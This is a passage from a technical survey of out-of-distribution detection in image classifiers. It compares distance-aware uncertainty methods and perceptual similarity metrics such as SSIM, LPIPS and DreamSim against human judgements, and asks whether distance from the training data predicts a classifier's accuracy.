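- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) also uses spectral normalisation but keeps an ordinary output layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class.

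All three need a distance d between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), which describes SNGP, says that d should reflect meaningful differences. For sentences, it suggests similarity of meaning instead of the number of changed words. But spectral normalisation limits how much Euclidean distance can stretch, and the first layer of an image classifier receives pixels, so in practice d is the L2 distance in pixel space. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the constraint depends on a fixed distance, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data.

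This constraint brings back the problems of pixel distance. In the earlier example of eight striped pixels, shifting the stripes by one pixel moved the image by 2.83, while replacing them with plain grey moved it by 1.41. If L₁ = 0.9 and L₂ = 1.2, the features of the shifted stripes must be at least 2.55 from the original's, and those of the grey image at most 1.70. The grey image's features must therefore be closer to the original's than the shifted stripes' features are.

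Looser constants avoid this but guarantee very little. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If spectral normalisation keeps any change in the correction to at most half the change in the input, each block multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5. Over ten blocks, the overall factor is only guaranteed to lie between about 0.001 and 58. Liu and colleagues aim only to preserve distances approximately, because they accept that strict preservation is impossible when a network has fewer features than inputs, and probably undesirable.

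*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that small constants make collapse worse because they pull the features closer to their average. This argument isn't convincing on its own, since dividing every feature by ten would do the same without changing which images are closest to each other.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compares the three methods with an ordinary network of the same type. The table shows AUROCs, averaged over 25 runs, for models trained on CIFAR-10.

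| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, uncertainty of class probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |

DDU improves on the ordinary network in every column, while DUQ does worse. It's unclear how much of DDU's gain comes from preserving distances, because DDU also replaces class probabilities with Gaussians fitted to the features, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network scored that way.

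Preserving distances directly addresses overlapping features and may reduce the overlap. But it doesn't address irrelevant directions and could make them a bigger problem, because a network that preserves more of the input also preserves more differences that don't matter.

### Normalisation and broader training

Defenders of feature distances can also point to Müller and Hein's tests on NINCO, where dividing feature vectors by their length and first training on the larger ImageNet collection both improved results considerably.

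Normalisation only partly answers the argument, because it removes one source of irrelevant variation, the length of the vector, but can't separate images whose features already coincide.

Broader training is a stronger reply because it can give the network the features it lacks. The car-and-truck argument also doesn't directly apply to a separate encoder such as DINOv2, which isn't a classifier trained only on the in-distribution classes. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes is useful, but they object that a broad encoder's features must still be weighted before anyone knows which OOD images will appear. The gap they found for ViT-G/14 supports this objection, although high AUROCs on many standard tests show that the remaining error can be small.

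### Learning from examples of unfamiliar images

Another approach is to estimate the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x) directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) does this for driving scenes, where a network labels every pixel as road, car and so on. The method pastes unfamiliar objects into training images and trains a second classifier to distinguish their features from the rest. If this classifier gives a pixel a probability q of being OOD, the estimated ratio is q / (1 − q), so a probability of 0.8 means a ratio of 4. The classifier also estimates how much evidence it has, which reduces overconfidence about objects unlike the pasted ones. Across five benchmarks, the method had an average false-positive rate of 2.5%, the lowest among the leading methods compared.

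This method addresses the question that Li and colleagues want detectors to answer, but it needs examples that resemble the OOD images it will meet. Li and colleagues showed this by training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Hölle and colleagues also leave the original network unchanged, so their method can't recover differences that the network's features have lost.

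A related method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about example OOD images. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift.

### Detecting errors instead of shifts

The last reply is that users mainly want a warning when the classifier is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the images it labels correctly, and argue that a detector should reject everything outside it. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes nearly the same goal, which is to keep images whose predicted label matches what a person would expect and reject the others.

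The two goals can conflict even if OOD detection is perfect. In Guérin and colleagues' example, a classifier correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 80.4% of the same images brightened by a factor of two. The table shows what a perfect OOD detector would do with 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 OOD images at those accuracies.

| OOD images | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct labels rejected |
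|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened photographs | 196 | 63 | 804 |
| New classes | 1,000 | 63 | 0 |

With brightened photographs, the detector misses about a quarter of the errors and rejects 804 correct labels. Images from new classes are always labeled wrongly, so rejecting them loses no correct labels, but the detector still misses the errors on ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector for 27 OOD datasets and two kinds of network. In most tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and it did worse with changed or adversarial images. They also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to find OOD images or the classifier's errors.

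The difference also affects how to read evidence that OOD images lie close to the training data. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, studied stylised pictures of ImageNet classes. They compared which connections inside the network were strongly active, rather than measuring feature distances. By this measure, a stylised class was much closer to its ordinary counterpart than ordinary classes were to one another. They suggest that reliable detection may need a different training objective, not just a better score for a trained network. But if the network labels a stylised penguin correctly, the image's closeness to ordinary penguins is a success. The stylised classes were also much closer to one another, which is more worrying because it could lead to errors.

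On this view, distance may be a poor test of whether the distribution has changed, but a different goal would be more useful. Li and colleagues agree that many users would rather have a classifier that copes with noisy images or images from a new hospital's scanner than one that rejects them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also allows for this, since its definition covers images to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

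Predicting errors instead of detecting OOD images doesn't help with new classes, though. Every dog that the three-class network labels as a cat is both OOD and misclassified, and Mahalanobis distance ranks such a dog as more unusual than a cat only slightly more often than the reverse.

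## Which distances agree with human judgements of similarity

The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats nearly the same features, although people can easily tell them apart. We can therefore also judge a distance by whether it agrees with people about which images are similar. This matters for OOD images because descriptions such as "a pencil sketch of a dog" or "a slightly blurred truck" depend on what a person sees. If a distance puts the blurred truck farther from the training photographs than the sketched dog, it will mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how different the pictures look.

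People can mean several things by "similar", and researchers have mostly studied three of them: how little a distortion changes a picture; how alike two pictures are in layout, pose and content; and how closely two objects are related as concepts. A distance can agree with human judgements of one kind of similarity but not another.

### Three sets of human judgements

The main dataset for distortions is BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected about 484,000 judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Each person saw a patch and two altered versions, and chose the one closer to the original. Some alterations were noise, blur, shifts and warps, and others imitated the flaws of image-processing neural networks. A second part of the dataset uses the output of real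 programs that sharpen, colour or enlarge pictures. The researchers chose small patches partly to keep people from judging by meaning.

People often disagree on this task, so a distance's score is the share of people whose choice it matches. If a fraction p of people prefer one version, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When four out of five people prefer the same version, this probability is 0.68. Average agreement is 82.6% for the distorted patches and 69.5% for the output of real programs. These figures serve as the human ceiling, but a distance could beat them by always picking the majority's choice, which would score 80% rather than 68% in the four-out-of-five case.

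*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced NIGHTS, a dataset of human similarity judgements that covers layout, pose and content. An image generator produced 100,000 triplets of pictures, each triplet from a single category, and people chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third. Ten rounds of voting removed the triplets on which people disagreed and left 20,019 with about seven unanimous votes each. Because the remaining votes are unanimous, the human ceiling is 100%, which by itself makes scores on NIGHTS look higher than scores on BAPPS. The scores also don't measure how well a metric matches human judgements on the roughly 80,000 discarded triplets.

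For concepts, the main dataset is THINGS, with pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. A person sees three pictures, such as an aardvark, an ambulance and a bed, and picks the odd one out. Fu and colleagues list 4.7 million triplets with one judgement each, so we can't tell from these data how often two people would agree. Random guessing is right a third of the time on this task, compared with half the time on BAPPS and NIGHTS.

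### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM, the structural similarity index, is a formula from 2004 that needs no trained network. It compares two small windows, x and y, at the same place in two images:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average pixel value in a window, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when light and dark pixels fall in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or uniform. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

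In the earlier example with four grey pixels, L2 distance put the half-brightness copy slightly farther from the original than the copy with one changed pixel. If the four pixels form a single window, SSIM reverses this order, with 0.64 for the dimmed copy and 0.59 for the other. The dimmed copy scores higher because it keeps the pattern of light and dark. But SSIM still compares fixed positions. If stripes shift by one pixel, the covariance becomes negative and SSIM falls to nearly −1, while plain grey scores about 0. SSIM therefore rates plain grey as closer to the original than the shifted stripes, as L2 distance does.

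Zhang and colleagues proposed LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which uses a trained network. It works in four steps:

1. Run both images through a network such as AlexNet and record the output of five layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in a grid laid over the image.
2. Scale the list at each position to length one.
3. Subtract the two images' lists at each position, multiply every difference by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
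4. Average the results over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ(x) − fₗₚ(x′))‖²,

where fₗₚ(x) is the scaled list for layer l at position p, Nₗ is the number of positions, wₗ holds the layer's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If all the weights are one, each term is twice the cosine distance. The AlexNet version has 1,152 weights, which the researchers fitted to the BAPPS judgements while leaving the network itself unchanged.

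The table gives each distance's agreement with people on BAPPS, in percent. BiGAN is a network trained on images without labels.

| Distance | Distorted patches | Output of real programs |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on pixels | 68.9 | 60.3 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Features of a network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| BiGAN features | 76.4 | 64.4 |
| AlexNet features | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78.7 | 65.3 |
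| People | 82.6 | 69.5 |

SSIM hardly improves on plain pixel distance (L2), while LPIPS beats it by 9.8 points on distorted patches and 5.0 points on the output of real programs. The 5.0-point gain is the fairer measure, because LPIPS learned its weights from the same kinds of distortion as those in the distorted patches. Most of the gain comes from training the network, since a network with random weights beats pixel distance by only 1.7 points on distorted patches. The training doesn't need labels, as BiGAN's score shows.

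Trained features improve on L2 distance more for ordinary distortions, such as blur, noise and shifts, than for distortions that imitate flaws in neural network output. On ordinary distortions, L2 distance agrees with people 59.9% of the time and AlexNet features agree 70.6% of the time. On the imitated network flaws, the figures are 77.8% and 83.1%. Blur is obvious to people but changes pixel values little. Zhang and colleagues also note that SSIM wasn't designed for shifts and warps.

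Older formulas do much better on tests where people rate image quality. On one such test, TID2013, Fu and colleagues report Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.687 for PSNR (L2 distance on a logarithmic scale), 0.720 for SSIM, 0.838 for LPIPS and 0.851 for FSIM, which, like PSNR and SSIM, uses no trained network. Even on BAPPS, learning from data may not be essential. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a distance based on predicting pixels from their neighbours, which uses no training data but is competitive with learned distances. So the case for using a trained network to judge distortions is weaker than the comparison with L2 and SSIM suggests.

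### Layout, pose and content

The differences are much larger on NIGHTS, where the pictures in a triplet don't line up pixel by pixel. The table shows how often each distance matched people's choice of image. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DISTS is a learned distance that gives special weight to texture.

| Distance | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 57.3 |
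| LPIPS | 70.7 |
| CLIP | 83.1 |
| DISTS | 86.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 |
| DINO | 90.1 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 90.8 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 |

Pixel distance and SSIM agree with human judgements only a little more often than guessing would, even though the voters on these triplets were unanimous. LPIPS compares features position by position, so it also does poorly when an object moves across the picture or changes its pose.

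DreamSim joins the features of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP into one vector per image and takes the cosine distance between vectors. Fu and colleagues adjusted about 0.67% of each network's parameters to fit people's choices of which of two images looked more like a reference image. If d₁ is the distance from the reference to the chosen image and d₂ the distance to the other one, training minimises max(0, 0.05 − (d₂ − d₁)), so the three images stop affecting the training once the chosen one is closer by at least 0.05.

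DreamSim was trained on other NIGHTS triplets, made by the same generator and filtered in the same way, so the comparison favours it. But it also outperforms LPIPS on a dataset that neither was trained on. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of three generated pictures looked most different overall. DreamSim matched their choice 65.1% of the time and LPIPS 53.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

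Other experiments also favour DreamSim over distances that compare local detail. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compares DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS on pieces of texture. Two pieces cut from the same photograph should be closer to each other than either is to an imitation, and DreamSim most consistently ranked them that way. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) examines when people judge a generated scene to be the same as the original. Low DreamSim distances predicted "same" answers, while pixel similarity had no effect.

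Fu and colleagues found that replacing the foreground object with random noise changed DreamSim's choices more than replacing the background did. Flipping the reference image had little effect. DreamSim is more sensitive to colour than DINO and OpenCLIP are.

Sketches are a useful test for OOD work because they show familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Fu and colleagues used photographs as queries and searched a set of sketches for matches. DreamSim's recall among the ten closest sketches was 0.32, compared with 0.20 for OpenCLIP, the next best. With sketches as queries and photographs as results, DreamSim and OpenCLIP did about equally well. DINO, DISTS and LPIPS did poorly because they tended to retrieve photographs with white or grey backgrounds. DINO had the highest score of any single network on NIGHTS, so a metric can agree well with human judgements on ordinary-looking pictures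 and still give poor distances when the style changes.

### Concepts

Tuning the networks on NIGHTS made them agree less with people on THINGS, while agreement on BAPPS mostly improved. Before tuning, CLIP and OpenCLIP agreed best with people on THINGS. As a possible explanation for the drop, Fu and colleagues suggest that people making quick judgements attend to appearance more than to category. The choice of triplets may also explain it, since all the pictures in a NIGHTS triplet show the same category, so tuning on them doesn't train a distance to compare objects from different categories.

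Researchers have also condensed 1.46 million THINGS judgements into 49 interpretable dimensions, such as whether something is an animal. A newer method trains a linear model to predict these dimensions from a network's features. It then computes the similarity of two objects as the chance that they belong together when compared with a third object, averaged over all possible third objects. When the method combined eight networks, its predicted similarities for 48 kinds of object outside THINGS correlated at 0.898 with human judgements. The best single networks were all versions of CLIP.

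This method works well across broad categories but not within them. When the pictures were all animals or all furniture, the correlation was at most 0.541. Near-OOD images often differ from the training data within a broad category, as cats differ from dogs. A high correlation on a varied set of objects is therefore poor evidence that a distance will match human judgements on near-OOD images.

Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, report much lower agreement. In their test, a person sees two pairs of items, either everyday words or pictures that stand for them, and chooses the pair that is more similar. They collected 2,875 judgements from 115 people and compared them with 12 embedding models, networks that turn text or images into vectors. Five of these models, four versions of CLIP and one similar model, accept images. On comparisons between pictures, these five matched people's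 choices between 58.5% and 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These low scores may be due more to the task than to the models. On comparisons that exactly two people had answered, including comparisons with words, the two gave the same answer only 52.8% of the time, a kappa of 0.056 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When people agree this little, no distance can match their judgements closely. The test also has only 100 comparisons between pictures, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst of the five.

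### Accuracy, size and training

Better classifiers seem to have features closer to human perception, but only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues found that, across networks similar to AlexNet, agreement with human judgements on BAPPS had a correlation of 0.64 with performance on a separate classification task. Fu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues for the finding that stronger features eventually become uncorrelated with perceptual similarity. The BAPPS results may already show this, since VGG, a larger and more accurate classifier than AlexNet, scores 67.0% overall, against AlexNet's 68.9%.

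A plausible reason is that a better classifier discards more of the variation that doesn't affect the label, such as slight blur, which people still notice.

Using a larger model doesn't help much on its own either. On NIGHTS, the largest CLIP model that Fu and colleagues tested scored 81.8%, below a smaller version's 83.1%, and OpenCLIP shows the same pattern. Yet Barkley and colleagues found that larger versions of DINOv3 were much better at detecting near-OOD images. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that the best encoder for detection also agrees best with human judgement.

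A network's training data and training objective (what it has to learn to do) seem to affect its agreement with human similarity judgements more than its architecture does. Muttenthaler and colleagues found this in a 2023 study, which *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites. Studies of the objective are often hard to interpret, though, because the networks they compare also differ in size and data.

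Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem by training one kind of network on different mixes of two objectives. The discriminative objective rewards correct labels, and the generative one rewards assigning high probability to real images. A number α sets the balance, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). They compared 11 settings of α with people on six tests, including BAPPS, judgements of how glossy a surface looks, and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

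In all six tests, a mixture with α between 0.3 and 0.8 matched human judgements best. On the part of BAPPS where people choose between two versions, the best setting was α = 0.6. On the part where people say whether two patches are the same, the network with α = 0.6 scored 57.5%, slightly below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%.

A mixture winning all six tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the 11 settings are mixtures. Even if α had no effect, a mixture would win all six about 30% of the time. Several tests also depend on labels, which a purely generative network never learns, so that end of the range is at a disadvantage. The gradual changes between neighbouring settings are more convincing. For example, agreement on shape rises steadily as the generative share grows.

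### Correcting features with human judgements

Researchers can adjust a network to fit human judgements directly, instead of hoping that training will produce human-like features. The results depend on how much of the network they adjust and which judgements they use.

Zhang and colleagues found that fitting only the 1,152 weights on top of AlexNet raised agreement with human judgements on the output of real programs from 65.0% to 65.3%. Adjusting the whole network gave higher agreement on the distortions used in training, 80.6% against 78.7%, but lowered agreement on that output to 64.3%. The network had apparently learned human judgements of those particular distortions at the expense of its more general features.

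Adjusting a few parameters can also fit a distance to a narrower group or task. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to reproduce target pictures with an image generator and then rank their attempts by similarity to the target. Refitting only the weights of LPIPS to these rankings made it agree with people significantly better.

On the other two datasets, tuning on NIGHTS improved agreement with human judgements about distortions but harmed agreement about concepts. A distance tuned on NIGHTS is therefore a reasonable choice for describing blurred or darkened images. For images of new classes, the same tuning may make the distances less human-like.

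### Tversky's objection

The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that human similarity doesn't behave like a distance at all. A distance is symmetric, so A is as far from B as B is from A. People, however, may say that a sketch is very like a photograph but that the photograph is less like the sketch. Tversky described each object by a set of features, in the everyday sense of properties, and wrote the similarity of a to b as

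s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where f measures the features that the two objects share, those that only a has, and those that only b has. If α is larger than β, the features that only a has count more.

Suppose a sketch has 4 features and a photograph has those 4 plus 6 more, such as colour and fur texture. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and with f counting features, the similarity of the sketch to the photograph is 4 − 0 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. The similarity of the photograph to the sketch is 4 − 0.8 × 6 − 0 = −0.8, so no symmetric distance can reproduce both numbers.

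Similarity also depends on context. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, and the answer changes depending on whether one compares colour or shape. This can break another rule of distances, the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third. The red square matches the red circle in colour, and the red circle matches the blue circle in shape, but the red square and the blue circle match in neither. If people switch between colour and shape as they compare, the two short distances may add up to less than the direct one.

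Asymmetry in human judgements does not rule out a symmetric measure, because one with a correction for how much each picture contains could reproduce the asymmetry. If f adds up over features, the formula can be rewritten as (θ + α + β) f(A ∩ B) − α f(A) − β f(B), where the first term is symmetric and each of the others depends on only one object. BAPPS and NIGHTS also hardly test for asymmetry, because they keep the same reference image throughout each question.

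Context is the harder problem, and researchers have addressed it in three ways. One is to collect only judgements that leave little room for choosing a context. Fu and colleagues kept only unanimous triplets for this reason. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also showed people two images in quick succession and asked whether they were the same, a question with a correct answer. Distances that did well on this test tended to do well on ordinary similarity judgements too. Restricting the judgements this way makes the data more reliable, but only by excluding the cases that Tversky's objection is about.

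The method with 49 dimensions averages over many contexts, since each new third object draws attention to something different about the first two. This gives a useful measure of overall similarity, though it may not match a person's judgement in a particular context.

The third approach is to specify the respect in which pictures are compared. Wang and colleagues collected more than a million judgements on 24,342 triplets of generated pictures, asking people to pick the odd one out in a specified respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time on average. LPIPS matched people's answers on 46.2% of the questions and DreamSim on 50.5%, because each metric computes the same distances whichever respect is specified. DreamSim did better, at 65.1%, when the question was about overall difference.

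Wang and colleagues then trained a network that takes two images and a description of the respect in which to compare them. Its agreement with people was 64.7%, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models they tried. But the network can't fully separate one respect from another. When the description specified only the number of objects, it still rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to a pair of something else.

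The same approach would suit OOD images, since a test set can be far from the training data in style and close in content. Wang and colleagues reproduce a small comparison which suggests that the choice of encoder partly determines the context. It uses 48 pictures that combine four objects, four backgrounds and three artistic styles. CLIP was better than DINOv2 at finding pictures in the same style (average precision of 13.1% against 6.8%) but worse at finding pictures of the same object (9.4% against 13.5%). All four scores are low because neither encoder takes the kind of similarity the user has in mind as an input.

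### Where people and networks come apart

A distance that agrees well with human judgements on ordinary images can still fail badly on adversarial images, which are made to fool it. A change to an image that is too small for people to notice can change its features a lot.

This can happen even with a single weighted sum. Suppose a feature adds up the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, each multiplied by either 1 or −1. Raising every number with a positive weight by one step out of 255, and lowering every other number by one step, raises the feature by 3,072 steps. The L2 distance in pixel space is only √3,072 ≈ 55 steps, and nobody would notice the difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the feature by about 55 steps, so the adversarial change has about 55 times the effect at the same pixel distance.

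LPIPS, CLIP and DreamSim also rely on neural networks, so similar attacks can work against them. Some researchers have tried to build perceptual distances that resist these attacks.

The opposite failure occurs with model metamers, which are images that a network represents in almost the same way as a natural picture but that people can't recognise. Researchers typically make one by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's features match those of a natural picture, such as a photograph of a dog. The feature distance between the two images is then close to zero, but a person sees a dog in the photograph and meaningless patterns in the metamer.

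Such images are possible because a network discards so much information. If AlexNet, with its 150,528 inputs and 4,096 features, were linear, at least 146,432 independent directions in pixel space would leave the features unchanged. Real networks are not linear, but they also map many different images to nearly the same features, and ordinary training does not ensure that those images look alike to people.

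Pixel distance does not fail in either of these ways, but it is unreliable for everyday changes, such as a new pose. A distance that agrees with human judgements on one kind of picture may therefore be misleading on another, as the table shows.

| Distance | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (L2) | The exact size of a change when images line up, such as added noise | How visible blur is; shifts, pose and content |
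| SSIM | Local patterns of light and dark, with less weight on brightness | Shifts and warps; pose and content |
| LPIPS | Blur, noise and other local distortions | Layout when objects move; matches between sketches and photographs |
| Classifier features | Differences that help to tell the training classes apart | Differences that don't affect the label; misled by adversarial images and metamers |
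| CLIP | Concepts, and style to some extent | Some details of colour and layout; differences within a narrow category |
| DreamSim | Foreground objects, pose, layout and colour together | Some relations between concepts; similarity in one named respect |

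## Whether distance from the training data predicts a model's errors

A distance metric that doesn't match human judgments can still be useful if a classifier makes more errors on images that are farther from the training data. Labelling images is expensive, so a hospital with a new scanner would like to know its classifier's accuracy on the new images before anyone labels them. If accuracy reliably falls as distance grows, the hospital could estimate it from distance alone.

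Researchers test whether distance predicts error by computing the distance and the error rate for many test sets or many models, then measuring how closely the two correlate. Besides Spearman correlation, they often report R², the share of the variation in error rates that a straight line accounts for. R² is 1 when all the points lie on the line.

### Estimating accuracy from distance

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, introduced this task under the name AutoEval. Their simplest method has five steps:

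1. Take labelled images that the classifier didn't train on.
2. Make many altered versions of the whole set, each with new backgrounds and three of six transformations, such as rotation or changed brightness. The labels carry over, so one can compute the classifier's accuracy on each version.
3. Measure the Fréchet distance between each version and the training set, using the classifier's own features.
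4. Fit a straight line that predicts accuracy from distance.
5. Measure the distance to a real, unlabelled test set and read its accuracy off the line.

They tried this with two classifiers, one trained on MNIST to recognize digits and one trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to recognize 12 kinds of object. On the altered sets, the Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both. The table shows the results on real test sets, in percent.

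| Test set | True accuracy | Estimate from distance alone | Estimate from distance and other statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The estimate for Caltech is almost 14 points too low. Caltech's photographs mostly show a prominent object against a simple background, which makes them easy to classify but unlike those in COCO. The distance is therefore large even though the classifier does very well.

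The last column comes from a small neural network whose inputs are the distance, the average features and a summary of their covariance. A distance measures the size of a shift but not its direction, and this network can learn that some directions are harmless. The network needs many more altered sets for training than the straight line, which works with as few as 50.

Counting the images to which the classifier gives a probability above 70% did even better on the photographs, with a typical error of 1.5 points, but was off by 18 points on the digits. The comparison used only five real test sets, so it can't establish which method is best. Deng and Zheng also warn that their method would give a wrong estimate for a test set made up entirely of new classes.

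### Distance to the closest augmentation

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, kept the test images fixed and varied the training data. They asked whether augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images) helps more when the alterations resemble the damage in the test images.

To compare alterations, they encode each one as the average change it makes to an image's features:

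f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where t is the alteration and h(x) stands for the features of x in the last hidden layer of a network trained without the augmentations under study. If three images have a feature with values 2, 5 and 8, and blurring changes these to 6, 8 and 13, the changes are 4, 3 and 5, so the blur has the value 4 for that feature. Subtracting the original features removes most of what the pictures show and leaves the effect of the alteration.

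The minimal sample distance is the distance from the average corruption to the closest augmentation in a large random sample A:

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖,

where c ranges over random instances of one corruption, such as motion blur of a given severity. The alternative is the distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption, which is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with x · y as its kernel.

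Suppose alterations are points on a line, with motion blur at 10 and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image, at 0. If 90% of the training augmentations are blur and 10% are noise, their mean is 9. When the test images contain impulse noise, the distance between means is therefore 9, but the minimal sample distance, which is the distance to the closest training augmentation, is 0. With 99% blur, the distance between means rises to 9.9 and the minimal sample distance is still 0. The minimal sample distance jumps to 10 only when the training data contains no noise.

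Mintun and colleagues trained networks on such mixtures and found that error tracked the distance to the closest training sample. As the share of training images with impulse noise fell, the distance between means grew steadily, but error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They suggest that a small share of similar training images is enough because networks can learn from rare examples.

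For the main experiment, they trained a network with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four of colour. They tested these networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15, the minimal sample distance had a Spearman correlation above 0.6 with the error rate, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The distance between means typically correlated poorly. Both rules used the same features, so the difference in correlation came from the rule for combining distances.

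The three exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much from image to image for their features to represent it well. Switching to another network's features left the pattern much the same, and the value for brightness fell to 0.08.

A further experiment went beyond correlation by varying the distance between the training alterations and the test corruptions. Networks were trained on selected subsets of 100,000 alterations drawn from AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of an image. About 100 of the alterations closest to the test corruptions were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, though never by more than about one point of accuracy. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around five points. Having no similar examples in training therefore hurt accuracy much more than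 seeing them more often helped.

### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If augmentation helps mainly because the augmented images resemble the corrupted test images, it should help less with unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, kept the ten farthest from the existing ones, and set the severities so that they were equally hard for a network with default training. The table shows error rates in percent. AutoAugment uses combinations of alterations selected by a search, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

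| Training | CIFAR-10-C | New corruptions of CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-C | New corruptions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian lowers the error by 8.8 points on the original corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. Five other robust networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop in performance, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

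At least one pair of conceptually similar corruptions was also far apart in feature space: impulse noise and blue noise, one of the new corruptions. Despite this distance, training with AugMix cut the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Distance to the closest training image

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage for the closest point in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, which tests models that predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to a picture. Each model predicts a neuron's firing rate as a weighted sum of the features that a pretrained network computes from the picture. The recordings come from seven monkeys over 109 sessions and cover 8,233 different images.

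For each session, the researchers split the images into training and test sets in 15 ways. For each split, they ranked the images by one of five attributes (hue, contrast, saturation, intensity or colour temperature) and held out those with high, low or medium values for testing. For example, a model might train on images with low and medium contrast and be tested only on high-contrast ones.

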